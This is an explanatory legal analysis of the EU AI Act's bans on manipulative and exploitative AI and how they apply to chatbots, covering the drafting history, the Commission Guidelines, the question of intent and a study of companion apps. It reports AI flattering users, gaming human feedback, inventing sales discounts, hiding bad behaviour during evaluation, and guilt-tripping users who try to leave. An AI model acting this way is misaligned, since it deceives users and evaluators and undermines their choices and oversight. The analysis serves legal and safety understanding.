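# Manipulation Prohibitions in AI Regulation and Their Application to General-Purpose Chatbots

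## What the ban says and whom it binds

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. As a regulation, it applies directly in every member state. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the bans in its Article 5 have applied since 2 February 2025. Two of those bans deal with manipulation. Article 5(1)(a), the manipulation ban, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. Article 5(1)(b), the exploitation ban, prohibits AI systems that take advantage of people's age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only where significant harm results or is reasonably likely.

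Neither ban mentions chatbots. Officials illustrated the first draft with examples of inaudible sounds and talking dolls. The wording that developed from it now has to cover products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which hold open-ended conversations with anyone who uses them.

### The risk tiers

The Act sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, describes four levels. Article 5 forbids the practices at the top level, whose risk the legislators found unacceptable. High-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores exams, may be sold if they meet a long set of requirements. A further group is subject to transparency duties. For instance, the provider of a chatbot must design it so that people learn they are talking to a machine. Everything else counts as minimal or no risk, and the Act leaves it to voluntary codes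 of conduct.

Article 5 now prohibits nine practices. Besides the two manipulation bans, the list includes bans on social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images. An amendment of July 2026 added a ban on AI systems that produce sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material, with effect from December 2026.

The tiers overlap. An ordinary chatbot sits in the transparency tier, but Article 5 can still apply to it because the article bans practices, not types of product. The ban applies when a particular chatbot, as a company offers it or as somebody uses it, does what the article describes.

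### The chatbot and the model beneath it

The Act treats a chatbot and the model that powers it as different things. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current definitions. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, did not change the wording of either manipulation ban.

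An *AI system* is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as content or recommendations, that "can influence physical or virtual environments". A *general-purpose AI model* is a component that can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and that developers can build into many different products. ChatGPT is an AI system made up of one of OpenAI's GPT models and the interface, standing instructions, filters and other software around it. The same model may also run a bank's customer-service assistant or a companion app, each of which is a separate AI system. The Act calls a system a *general-purpose AI system* if it is based on a general-purpose model and can itself serve a variety of purposes. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all in this category.

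The distinction between AI models and AI systems entered the Act late in its drafting. The Council of the European Union, where the member states' governments negotiate, added a title on general-purpose AI *systems* in its 2022 text. The European Parliament then defined a separate "foundation model" in 2023, and the final Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models. The distinction matters here because Article 5 covers only AI systems. A company that only trains a model and supplies it to other developers is subject to the chapter on models, while whoever turns the model into a chatbot is subject to Article 5. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do both, so both sets of rules apply to them, for different parts of what they sell.

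### Providers and deployers

The bans bind two main kinds of actor. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has somebody develop it, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name or brand, whether or not it charges for it. OpenAI is the provider of ChatGPT. A *deployer* uses an AI system under its own authority. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) (the Guidelines), which explain Article 5 in detail, define "authority" as responsibility for deciding to deploy the system and for how it is used. An insurer that puts a supplier's finished chatbot on its website is the deployer, even though its employees operate the chatbot. If the insurer instead commissions a chatbot and launches it under its own brand, it becomes a provider, and it may well be a deployer too.

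The definition of deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so somebody who asks ChatGPT for advice at home is neither provider nor deployer. The provider's obligations still apply. In the most familiar case, one person alone with a general-purpose chatbot, the ban therefore applies to the company that offers it. In the European Commission's view, the exception does not cover fraud, because criminal activity is never purely personal, even when the offender seeks no economic gain.

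Three acts can breach the bans. *Placing on the market* means making a system available in the EU for the first time, and online access through a website or a programming interface is enough. *Putting into service* means supplying a system for first use, or starting to use one's own, for its intended purpose. The intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. The Act does not define *use*, but the European Commission reads it broadly, to cover any moment in the system's life after release and any misuse that amounts to a prohibited practice, foreseeable or not. The ban applies to a deployer's conduct whether or not the provider's terms of use allowed it.

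A provider outside the EU, in California for example, falls under the Act if it offers its chatbot in the EU or if people there use the system's output. Releasing a system under a free and open-source licence does not exempt it from Article 5. The Act does not cover research and testing before release, so a laboratory may study manipulative behaviour in a chatbot that it could not lawfully sell. This exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions.

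### The wording of the two bans

The manipulation ban is a single long sentence. The European Commission breaks it into four conditions, which in plain words are these:

1. Somebody places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
3. The technique aims at materially distorting the behaviour of a person or group, or has that effect. It does so by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", with the result that they decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
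4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to somebody, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban applies only if all four conditions hold at once and a plausible causal link runs from the technique through the distortion to the harm. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the data protection think tank Future of Privacy Forum, counts this link as a fifth condition. Suppose a shop's chatbot invents a deadline and hurries a customer into a thirty-euro purchase that she would otherwise have skipped. The technique is deceptive and may well have changed her decision, but thirty euros is hardly significant harm, so the case would fall under consumer law rather than the manipulation ban.

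The exploitation ban shares the first and last of these conditions and differs in between. It requires no particular technique. The system must instead exploit a vulnerability that a person or a specific group has because of "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". It must again have the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour, but the sentence contains nothing about impairing an informed decision. That omission makes sense for small children, whose decisions may not have been well informed to begin with. (Germany's federal network regulator, in the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, lists the same components for both bans, subliminal and manipulative techniques included. For the exploitation ban this is a slip, and the statute does not support it.)

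The Bundesnetzagentur also gives an example for each ban: chatbots that promote self-harm to users for the manipulation ban, and an AI-powered toy that encourages children to complete risky challenges for the exploitation ban. These examples are shorthand, and a regulator would still have to establish that a particular chatbot or toy meets every condition of the relevant ban.

The European Commission's *Recital 29*, the official online text, says both bans are meant to protect people's "autonomy, decision-making and free choices". Recitals are the numbered explanations that open an EU law and guide its interpretation without laying down rules of their own. Under this one, a technique can count as manipulative even when people notice it, if they still cannot resist it. Harm may build up over time, and the provider or deployer need not have intended significant harm. However, the recital warns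 against presuming an intention to distort behaviour where the distortion comes from outside factors that the provider or deployer could neither foresee nor control. It also protects lawful medical treatment, such as psychological therapy, and says that common and legitimate advertising practices that comply with the law are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

### From the 2021 proposal to the 2024 text

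The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, and its version of the manipulation ban was much narrower. It covered only subliminal techniques deployed "in order to" materially distort a person's behaviour, and the harm had to be physical or psychological. The companion ban protected groups vulnerable through age or physical or mental disability.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, an early and influential legal critique, expected these provisions to have little practical effect. They reported the Commission's own examples, which they thought "border on the fantastical": a sound that truck drivers cannot hear but that keeps them driving longer than is safe, and a doll whose voice assistant coaxes a child into dangerous games. Their more serious objections were legal, starting with the words "in order to", which required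 intent. Few vendors would admit to intent, least of all those selling general-purpose systems that customers configure themselves. The test also covered harm to individuals but not to groups, and it was poorly suited to harm that builds up through events too minor to count on their own.

Civil society organisations also pressed for changes. In January 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced technology, published a short policy paper, *Manipulation and the AI Act*, asking legislators to remove "subliminal techniques" from Article 5 and add societal harm to the list of harms.

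The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) changed the ban's wording on intent from "in order to" to "with the objective to or the effect of". It also extended the exploitation ban to people in a specific social or economic situation. Ministers adopted this compromise text as their negotiating position in December 2022. Both changes were therefore in the Council's text six months before Parliament voted, although the Future of Privacy Forum credits them to Parliament. The Council kept the Commission's wording on technique and harm.

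Parliament opened up the list of techniques. It adopted its amendments on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions according to its own summary of the file, the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a paper on the Act's undefined terms, quotes the new wording, which set "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" beside subliminal ones and brought in groups of persons. The same amendments, in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), renamed the "user" of an AI system the "deployer". The final text, which Parliament approved in March 2024, combines the two institutions' versions:

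| Manipulation ban | Commission, April 2021 | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | Subliminal | Subliminal | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive | As Parliament |
| Link to distortion | "In order to" distort | Objective or effect | Objective or effect | Objective or effect |
| Whose behaviour | A person's | A person's | A person's or a group's | A person's or a group's |
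| Impaired decision | Not required | Not required | Required | Required |
| Chance of harm | Likely | Reasonably likely | Likely | Reasonably likely |
| Kind of harm | Physical or psychological | Physical or psychological | Significant | Significant |

The changes in the table widened the ban in some ways and narrowed it in others. Dropping the words "physical or psychological" extended it to financial harm, which is important for sales bots and investment scams. But the word "significant" added a threshold of severity that the 2021 text lacked. Parliament, which did the most to widen the ban elsewhere, also narrowed it by requiring an impaired decision.

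The critics got part of what they asked for. The word "effect" addresses the objection about intent, at least in the wording, and Recital 29 now acknowledges accumulated harm. The ban now covers manipulative and deceptive techniques, as the Future of Life Institute wanted, though it still covers subliminal ones too. Societal harm was never added to Article 5. Parliament put the phrase in a general recital about the risks of AI, and the closest wording in the ban is harm to a "group of persons".

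Parliament's version exempted therapeutic uses, which *Strengthening the EU AI Act* criticised on the ground that the European Medicines Agency does not regulate digital therapeutics. The final article does not include the exemption, leaving only the passage on medical treatment in Recital 29, which is tied to applicable law and medical standards.

### The standing of the Guidelines

The Act does not define "subliminal", "manipulative" or "deceptive", so lawyers now take much of the detail from the Guidelines, which Article 96 requires the Commission to issue. The Commission published them as a draft on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans began to apply. Its covering decision, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2025), approved only the content. It postponed formal adoption until translations into all the official languages were ready, and stated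 that the Guidelines would be applicable only from then. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, the translations have been available since 29 July 2025. For almost six months, companies were therefore bound by the bans but had only a draft of the Commission's interpretation.

Even in final form, the Guidelines are not binding. Their examples are indicative, each case needs its own assessment, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. National authorities will probably still follow the Guidelines, as the Bundesnetzagentur already does in its public overview.

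This matters most where the Commission has decided something the statute leaves open. For example, it argues that the prohibitions should be read narrowly, because breaches of them interfere most with other people's freedoms and draw the Act's highest fines. A court might agree, or it might give more weight to Recital 29's purpose of protecting people's autonomy and read the prohibitions more broadly.

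## Subliminal, manipulative and deceptive techniques

An AI system meets the second condition of the manipulation ban if it uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, alone or in combination. Recital 29 distinguishes these techniques from ordinary persuasion, and the Guidelines do so in far more detail.

### The three definitions

Recital 29 describes two groups of techniques: sounds, images or video that are "beyond human perception", and manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair a person's autonomy, whether or not the person notices them. The recital does not distinguish between manipulation and deception.

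The Commission does draw one. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, the February 2025 text of the Guidelines, gives the terms these meanings:

- A *subliminal technique* can influence behaviour while the person remains unaware of the influence, of how it works, or of its effects on her decisions, values or opinions. Examples include images that flash by too quickly to register, speech hidden under other sounds, and faint touch.
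- A *purposefully manipulative technique* is one whose design or objective aim is to influence, alter or control behaviour in a way that undermines autonomy and free choice. It typically exploits cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or the person's circumstances. Examples include background audio that makes users anxious, and highly persuasive messages tailored to somebody's personal data.
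- A *deceptive technique* presents false or misleading information with the objective or the effect of deceiving people and influencing their behaviour, again in a way that undermines their autonomy.

These categories overlap. A manipulative technique is also subliminal if it works outside awareness. The Commission expects manipulation and deception to reinforce each other, because once emotional pressure has primed a user's biases, the user is less likely to question a false claim.

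Zhong, O'Neill and Hoffmann (2023), who applied psychology and behavioural economics to the draft ban in *Regulating AI*, distinguish deception from manipulation more neatly. Following the philosopher Shlomo Cohen, they hold that deception corrupts the content of a judgement with false data, while manipulation corrupts its form, the way the person gets from the data to a conclusion. A sales bot deceives a customer if it invents a deadline, and manipulates her if it brings up a real one in every message until she can think of little else.

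### Can readable text be subliminal?

A user can see a chatbot's replies in full and read them at her own pace. Whether they can still be "beyond a person's consciousness" depends on whether she must be unaware of the stimulus itself or only of its influence.

*What Is a Subliminal Technique?* (Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues, 2023) gives a narrow and a broad definition of the term. It was based on a draft of the EU AI Act that mentioned subliminal techniques but not manipulative or deceptive ones. Under the narrow definition, which comes from psychology, a stimulus is subliminal if it is strong enough to affect behaviour but too weak for the person to be aware of perceiving it. Under the broad definition, which *Strengthening the EU AI Act* quotes and endorses, a technique is subliminal if the person is likely to remain unaware of the influence attempt, of how it works, or of its effects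 on their decisions, values or beliefs.

Bermúdez and colleagues, whose work Huawei funded, argued for the broad definition, which they meant as a guide for designers rather than a test of legal compliance. They thought the science behind the narrow definition was shaky. Subliminal stimuli have weak effects that tend to vanish within a tenth of a second, and they seem to trigger an action only in people who already intend it. The same stimulus can also be imperceptible to a tired person and obvious to an alert one. Their main objection was that the narrow definition leaves out most of the covert influence that worries people. Uber, for instance, discouraged drivers from ending their shifts by telling them how close they were to an arbitrary earnings target, such as $6 short of $40. The drivers could read the message but may not have realized that the target was there to make logging off feel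 like a loss. A chatbot can easily send similar messages.

On the narrow reading, almost nothing in a typed conversation counts as subliminal. The three subliminal techniques that Zhong and colleagues found most often in the literature were flashed images, masked sounds or pictures, and conceptual priming. Only priming uses words that people consciously read. In its best-known experiment, participants who had seen words associated with old age, such as "wrinkles", walked to the elevator more slowly than a control group, but later attempts to replicate the result failed. Voice and image features offer more opportunities for subliminal techniques, since a system could hide speech under music or a picture inside another picture. In 2023 Zhong and colleagues knew of no concrete evidence that AI had manipulated anyone subliminally, though they thought AI might make such techniques more effective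 by tailoring the exposure to each user's perception.

The European Commission adopted the broad reading, in wording very close to that of Bermúdez and colleagues. But its examples suggest a narrower reading, because nearly all of them are sensory tricks. Only two would easily apply to a text chat: misdirection, which draws attention to one thing so that the person overlooks another, and altering a user's sense of time so that they become impatient or dependent.

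The broad reading might also be harder to defend in court now than it was in 2023. The draft recital that Bermúdez and colleagues relied on mentioned "other subliminal techniques" besides imperceptible stimuli, but the final text replaces this phrase with "other manipulative or deceptive techniques". This suggests that the legislators moved covert influence through visible messages into the new categories and left "subliminal" with its ordinary, narrow sense. The broad reading would also count much everyday persuasion as subliminal, because hardly anyone knows exactly how a chatbot or a well-told story influences them. Only the other conditions of the ban would then exclude such persuasion.

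The choice of reading will not decide most chatbot cases, since covertly steering a user in plain text probably counts as manipulative or deceptive anyway. The choice could still make a regulator's work easier, because the word "purposefully" qualifies only the manipulative techniques.

### Hidden influence, bypassed reason and exploited weakness

Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative, and their accounts give different results for chatbots.

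Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who write on the ethics of technology, define manipulation as hidden influence that subverts another person's power to decide. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* calls this view the most influential in the field but points to a classic counterexample, the guilt trip. A son may know exactly what his mother is doing when she sighs that she will manage alone, and still cancel his holiday. The definition therefore works well for a chatbot that secretly favours a sponsor but badly for one that begs the user to stay.

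On another view, manipulation bypasses a person's capacity to weigh reasons. The idea that manipulation distorts the form of judgement is a version of this view. Zhong and colleagues tie it to the psychology of fast, automatic thinking and list mental shortcuts that an AI system might trigger, such as judging a risk by how easily examples come to mind. But plenty of harmless influence also bypasses reasoning, including a friendly tone and the "nudges" with which governments steer people towards better choices. The view also fits guilt trips poorly, because they often give their target a reason, namely that somebody will be hurt.

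The third account treats manipulation as the exploitation of a weakness, such as a bias, a fear or an unmet need. This covers both guilt trips and the targeting of lonely users. But the account requires a theory of what counts as a weakness, and a manipulator can exploit good qualities just as well. For example, a chatbot can play on a user's politeness or curiosity.

EU law draws on each of these accounts. Recital 29 does not require secrecy, since it includes techniques that people notice but cannot resist. The European Commission's definition of manipulative techniques is closest to the exploitation account, with the loss of autonomy determining which exploitation counts. Its description of subliminal techniques as bypassing a person's "rational defences" follows the second account. In its passage on consent, the Commission returns to secrecy, writing that people in persuasive interactions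 are aware of the attempt, while in manipulative ones "the lack of awareness" takes away their freedom of choice. Taken literally, that passage would excuse an open guilt trip, which is hard to reconcile with the recital. Elsewhere the Commission describes manipulation as covert only "in most cases", so it is probably best to treat secrecy as strong evidence of manipulation but not to treat openness as a defence.

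### Where lawful persuasion ends

The ban does not cover lawful persuasion, which the European Commission allows to appeal to emotions as well as reason. A system that persuades explains its objectives and how it works, gives relevant and accurate information, and leaves people able to evaluate that information and choose freely. Persuasion is supposed to benefit both sides, whereas manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. A system that complies with data protection and other relevant law is also more likely to fall outside the ban.

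The Commission's examples are fairly easy to classify. A system is persuading users if it recommends products through a transparent algorithm, based on preferences they can control. An advertising system manipulates customers if it secretly reads their emotions and offers them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy. Consent can make a technique acceptable that would otherwise look suspect. For example, a language course may use subliminal cues if learners know about them and freely agree.

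These criteria are hard to apply to chatbots. Self-interest alone is not evidence of manipulation, since honest sales assistants also serve their employer's interests. Full transparency is difficult because a company can publish a chatbot's standing instructions and describe its training, but it cannot explain why a particular sentence influenced a particular user. The Future of Privacy Forum considers parts of the test "highly subjective", especially the inclusion of influence on people's values and opinions.

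A chatbot that gives accurate, balanced answers without explaining its objectives fits neither description. It does not quite meet the standard for persuasion, but it does not manipulate anyone. It should fall outside the ban because the Commission wants the prohibitions read narrowly.

### Flattery, feelings and hidden sponsors

Chatbots tend towards sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy. A compliment is not in itself a banned technique, but some sycophantic praise might be. If a user asks whether to put her savings into a café, a chatbot may praise a plan whose flaws it would have listed for a neutral enquirer. The praise misleads her about the plan, so it could count as deception. It also works through her wish for approval, which suggests manipulation. The European Commission warns that systems can use manipulative techniques to "game" training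 based on human feedback, and cites research on sycophancy in support, but it does not discuss flattery as such. The boundary between sycophancy and tact remains unclear, since a good teacher also softens criticism.

A chatbot's claims to have feelings are harder to classify. The Commission accepts that a companion chatbot may use human-like design to be more appealing and hold users' attention, provided that it avoids other manipulative or deceptive practices likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. But when the same features make users emotionally dependent, the Commission treats this as an example of psychological harm. Whether "I missed you" is deceptive depends on the reader. A user playing out a romance with a fictional character knows that the line is part of the fiction, but one who has come to believe that the bot suffers in her absence does not, even if she knows that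 it is software. Recital 29 notes that people who are aware of a technique "can still be deceived" by it. So the notice that a separate rule requires, telling users that they are talking to a machine, reduces the risk of deception but does not eliminate it.

Hidden commercial steering is an easier case. If a chatbot recommends a hotel because the owner paid for the recommendation, but presents the choice as neutral, it misleads the user about why it chose that hotel. This is deceptive, and on the broad reading also subliminal, because the user does not know that anyone is trying to influence her. Clearly labeling the hotel as sponsored would remove most of the objection. The European Commission gives a similar example of a chatbot that uses imperceptible cues or exploits users' emotional dependency in advertisements.

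Whether a one-sided argument is deceptive depends largely on what the user asked for. A case against nuclear power gives a student what she wanted if she requested it, but may mislead her if she asked for an overview, even if every sentence is true. The Commission's definition covers misleading as well as false information, and it draws on EU consumer law, under which accurate information can mislead because of how a trader presents it. An undeclared slant in a supposedly neutral answer can therefore count as a deceptive technique, but open advocacy should not.

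### Honest errors and false identities

Chatbots also state falsehoods that nobody planned. The usual word for this is *hallucination*, and the European Commission largely exempts it. A generative system that "incidentally" presents false information "may not be considered" to deploy a deceptive technique, given the current limits of the technology. The Commission says this may apply in particular where three things are true:

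- The provider has properly informed users about the system's limitations.
- The provider has built in appropriate safeguards to keep such errors to a minimum.
- The system is neither intended for nor deployed in sensitive contexts, such as health, education or elections, where serious harm is likely.

The Future of Privacy Forum reduces this to one condition, that the provider has told users about the possibility. The Commission's version is stricter, and small print under the chat window would not satisfy it. The third condition is hard to apply to an open-ended chatbot, because people will ask it about their symptoms even if its provider never markets it for medical use. The Guidelines leave open whether that counts as deployment in a health context.

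The word "incidentally" also limits the exemption for hallucinations. The Commission treats systems as deceptive if they learn to deceive because deception improves their performance at a task. The exemption therefore does not cover discounts that a sales bot invents because invented discounts closed sales during its training.

The Commission's plainest example of deception is a chatbot that runs a scam by using a synthetic voice to pose as someone's friend or relative. The technique depends on the person being "effectively deceived" about who is speaking. A woman who asks a chatbot to talk like her late father knows she is not talking to him, but his elderly sister would be deceived if someone phoned her using the same voice and she had not heard of his death.

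The Commission also gives, as an example of deception, a system that learns to recognise when it is being evaluated, suspends its undesired behaviour and resumes it afterwards. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* contains the same example in nearly identical words, and proposed a definition of deception broad enough to cover systems that misrepresent their own goals, capabilities or knowledge. Such behaviour is a serious problem for safety testing, but it does not fit the ban easily. It deceives the testers, and a regulator would have to show that it distorted somebody's decision and that harm followed from that decision.

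### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a Harvard Business School working paper, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied emotional pressure by companion chatbots already on the market, looking at how they respond when a user tries to leave. Across three sets of chatbot conversations, the share in which users said goodbye ranged from 11.5% to 23.2%, and in two of the sets it rose above half for the longest conversations.

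The researchers then audited six popular apps. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, wrote the user's side of each conversation and, after four exchanges, sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The team collected 200 replies to these farewells from each app, and two researchers independently checked every reply for six tactics that the team had identified in the material. At least one tactic appeared in 59% of PolyBuzz's replies, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.ai's and 13.5% of Chai's. None appeared in the replies from Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. The headline figure of 37.4% is the average for the first five apps, and it falls to 31% when Flourish is included.

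To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk for 15 minutes to "Jessie", a companion chatbot they built on GPT-4. Each participant then sent a farewell and received, at random, either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies. Participants could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. Those who got the neutral goodbye stayed for 16 seconds on average.

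| Tactic | Reply in the experiment | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average stay after the reply | Technique under the Guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | Manipulative |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 42 seconds | Manipulative; deceptive if the user believes it |
| Pressure to respond | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 55 seconds | Manipulative |
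| Fear of missing out | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% | 98 seconds | Manipulative; deceptive if there is nothing to say; subliminal on the broad reading |
| Physical or coercive restraint | "No, you're not going." | 13% | 63 seconds | Manipulative |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Not tested | 3% | Not tested | Doubtful; may be a simple failure to react |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies combined tactics. The last column applies the Commission's definitions. De Freitas and colleagues compare the tactics to the Act's "subliminal" techniques, but that is the weakest fit for most of them, because participants read every word and usually saw that the bot was trying to keep them. The researchers examined 250 conversations in which people kept writing after a manipulative reply. In about three quarters of these, people said again that they wanted to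 leave, and 43% of participants answered politely, some of them reassuring the bot. Open pressure such as a guilt trip can therefore still have some effect. In the statistical analysis, neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the longer stays, but anger explained some of the extra messages, as people wrote back to object.

The promise of "one more thing" worked differently, through curiosity, and kept people longest. All the participants in that group whose conversations the researchers examined wanted to know what the bot had to say. A further experiment with 1,160 people found the effect just as strong after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. De Freitas's (2026) webinar summary, which shares the paper's title, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, adds that people who perceive manipulative intent are less susceptible to the curiosity hook. The hidden-influence account therefore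 has some merit for this tactic, because concealment is part of what makes it effective.

Customers may not punish companies for using the curiosity hook. In the last experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies in an imagined exchange and judged the company behind it. They rated all five tactics as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. But the curiosity hook, unlike the clinging and coercive replies, did not make them more inclined to quit the app, warn others or hold the company liable.

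These results are limited as evidence about the ban. The researchers told participants to say goodbye at the end of a paid task, so the experiment does not show how long people who needed to be elsewhere would have stayed. The audit deliberately left out general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. De Freitas and colleagues also did not establish where the replies came from. The companies may have written them into their chatbots' instructions or rewarded them in training, or may not have known how common the replies were.

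## Whether anyone must have intended the manipulation

The companies behind the companion apps may or may not have planned the clinging farewells, and the manipulation ban is ambiguous about whether that matters. The technique must be "purposefully manipulative", which suggests that someone must have intended the manipulation. But it need only have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour, which suggests that intent is unnecessary.

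A company might intend to harm people, to distort their decisions, or merely to use a manipulative technique on them. Under Recital 29, nobody has to prove that the company intended the harm. Nobody has to prove that it intended the distortion either, because the prohibition also covers techniques that have the "effect" of distorting decisions. Whether the company must have intended to use the technique depends on the word "purposefully", which clearly does not apply to subliminal techniques. Grammatically, the word could apply to both manipulative and deceptive techniques, but the European Commission applies it only to manipulative ones.

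### Three readings of "purposefully"

On the strictest reading of "purposefully manipulative", the provider or deployer must have meant to manipulate people. The argument has three premises. The first is that acting purposefully ordinarily means acting with an aim. The second is that only people, and companies acting through people, can legally have aims. Krook, in *Manipulation and the AI Act: Large Language Model Chatbots and the Danger of Mirrors*, a legal paper from the University of Antwerp, notes that patent offices and courts in Europe and the United States have refused to recognise AI systems as inventors. The third is that "purposefully" presumably adds something, since Parliament could have written "manipulative" alone when it widened the ban in 2023. If all three premises hold, the ban does not cover manipulation that nobody planned, unless that manipulation also counts as subliminal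 or deceptive.

This reading rewards ignorance, because a company that never checked what its training encouraged would be legally safer than one that checked and carried on. It would also bring back an old complaint about the 2021 draft, that hardly any vendor admits to wanting to manipulate its customers.

An objective reading looks for the purpose in the technique instead. The adverb "purposefully" describes techniques that an AI system "deploys", and the sentence doesn't mention anyone's state of mind. How a technique works also often shows what it is for. A guilt trip, for example, is a way of making somebody stay, whoever wrote it. And if a regulator had to prove a plan to manipulate, the word "effect" would add little, since anyone with such a plan usually also aims to change a decision. That argument is weakened by the fact that "effect" would still matter for subliminal and deceptive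 techniques. On this reading, a technique qualifies if it is apt to manipulate. But then "purposefully manipulative" means much the same as "manipulative", and one freak reply in a million conversations might qualify.

The remaining possibility is that the purpose belongs to the system. The Act's definition of an AI system allows for implicit as well as explicit objectives, and training can produce an objective that no engineer wrote down, such as keeping the user in the conversation. If a chatbot regularly uses guilt trips because they serve that objective, it uses them purposefully in a sense that does not require a mind. On this reading, "purposefully" separates a learned pattern from a fluke. The practical difficulty is finding out what the system's objective is.

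### What the Commission decided

The European Commission rejects the strictest reading and draws on both of the others. In the February 2025 text of the Guidelines, paragraph 67 defines purposefully manipulative techniques by what they "are designed or objectively aim" to do. Paragraph 69 extends the ban to systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". According to the paragraph, this can happen when the training data contain many examples of manipulation or when the system learns to game human feedback. Paragraph 73 takes the same position on deception.

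Paragraphs 76 and 83 make the corresponding point about distortion, for which intent is sufficient but not necessary. Under paragraph 82, the objective of distorting behaviour may be the provider's, the deployer's or the system's own. The Commission distinguishes this objective from the system's intended purpose, because companies seldom mention a manipulative objective in their instructions or marketing.

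Paragraph 69 makes an exception for manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental", which does not count as purposeful if the provider took suitable precautions against any significant harm that was reasonably likely. The Commission does not define "incidental", but it presumably means occasional and unsystematic.

The condition is logically odd, because a provider's precautions cannot change whether the system's behaviour was purposeful. It makes more sense as a rule that holds a provider responsible for manipulation it never intended if it could have foreseen serious harm and did too little to prevent it. Such a rule is close to the ordinary legal idea of negligence.

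In paragraph 84's example, a provider offers a chatbot to help people live healthily, but the chatbot exploits some users' weaknesses and gets them to exercise excessively without rest or water. If the provider could reasonably expect certain users to follow this advice and suffer harm such as a heart attack, the ban applies even though the provider did not intend the harm. Paragraph 94 concerns what the provider or deployer could have foreseen. Paragraph 95 lists suitable precautions, including clear information about the system's limits, user controls and adherence to industry standards. Paragraph 96 applies Recital 29's exception for outside factors to, for example, depression caused by events in the user's private life.

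These paragraphs do not settle the case where a provider takes every reasonable precaution and its chatbot still learns a stable manipulative habit. The behaviour is not incidental, so paragraph 69 does not excuse it. But paragraphs 84 and 94 treat missing precautions as part of the case against the provider, which suggests that thorough precautions would count in its favour.

The Future of Privacy Forum also concludes that the ban applies without an intention to manipulate, though it considers the overall threshold high. A court could still disagree, since the Guidelines do not bind it, and a company's lawyers would no doubt quote the Commission's call for a narrow reading in paragraph 57. Laws elsewhere differ on whether intent is required. Texas requires it in its AI law. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that, in financial markets,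 the United States treats manipulation as an intentional wrong while the United Kingdom does not.

### Chatbots that mirror their users

Krook doubts that the ban will do much about chatbots, mainly because of mirroring, which in psychology means responding to another person's mood with a similar one, as when a friend looks sad at a funeral. People tend to like those who mirror them. Developers increasingly build chatbots that detect a user's feelings and respond in kind, because this raises satisfaction and keeps people talking. Krook thinks mirroring becomes dangerous when the user's mood is bad. The chatbot reflects the user's despair, and the user feels understood and trusts it more. This can continue for weeks without any single message looking like manipulation.

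Krook's main example is a Belgian man who died by suicide in 2023, after six weeks of intensive conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. According to the newspaper reports that Krook cites, the man was in despair about the climate and the chatbot systematically reinforced his mood. His widow believes he would still be alive without those conversations. Krook accepts that on one reading the ban fits this case, but he says that proving the chatbot "purposefully" manipulated the man is "an exceptionally high bar". The company wanted a friendly, engaging product and, indirectly, its users' attention, and the man's death served neither aim.

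Krook then considers what could count as intent without a plan to manipulate. A company's marketing may reveal what it wanted, as with the promise of "an actual emotional connection" in marketing for the companion app Replika. The law can also recognise indirect intent, which Krook illustrates with Jeremy Bentham's example of a hunter who shoots at a deer knowing that he will probably hit the king. Finally, Krook reads the Act as treating foreseeable results as intended ones, and suggests that publicity about cases like the Belgian one has made such harm foreseeable.

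These arguments conflict. If foreseeability is enough, "purposefully" is not an exceptionally high bar. Krook worked from Parliament's draft of the recital, and his paraphrase of Article 5(1)(a) mentions the objective of distorting behaviour but leaves out the words "or the effect". Because the Article also covers effects, a company can't rule out distortion by showing that it only wanted a friendly product. On the Commission's reading, that motive does not settle whether the technique is purposefully manipulative either, and mirroring that developers deliberately train for is hardly incidental.

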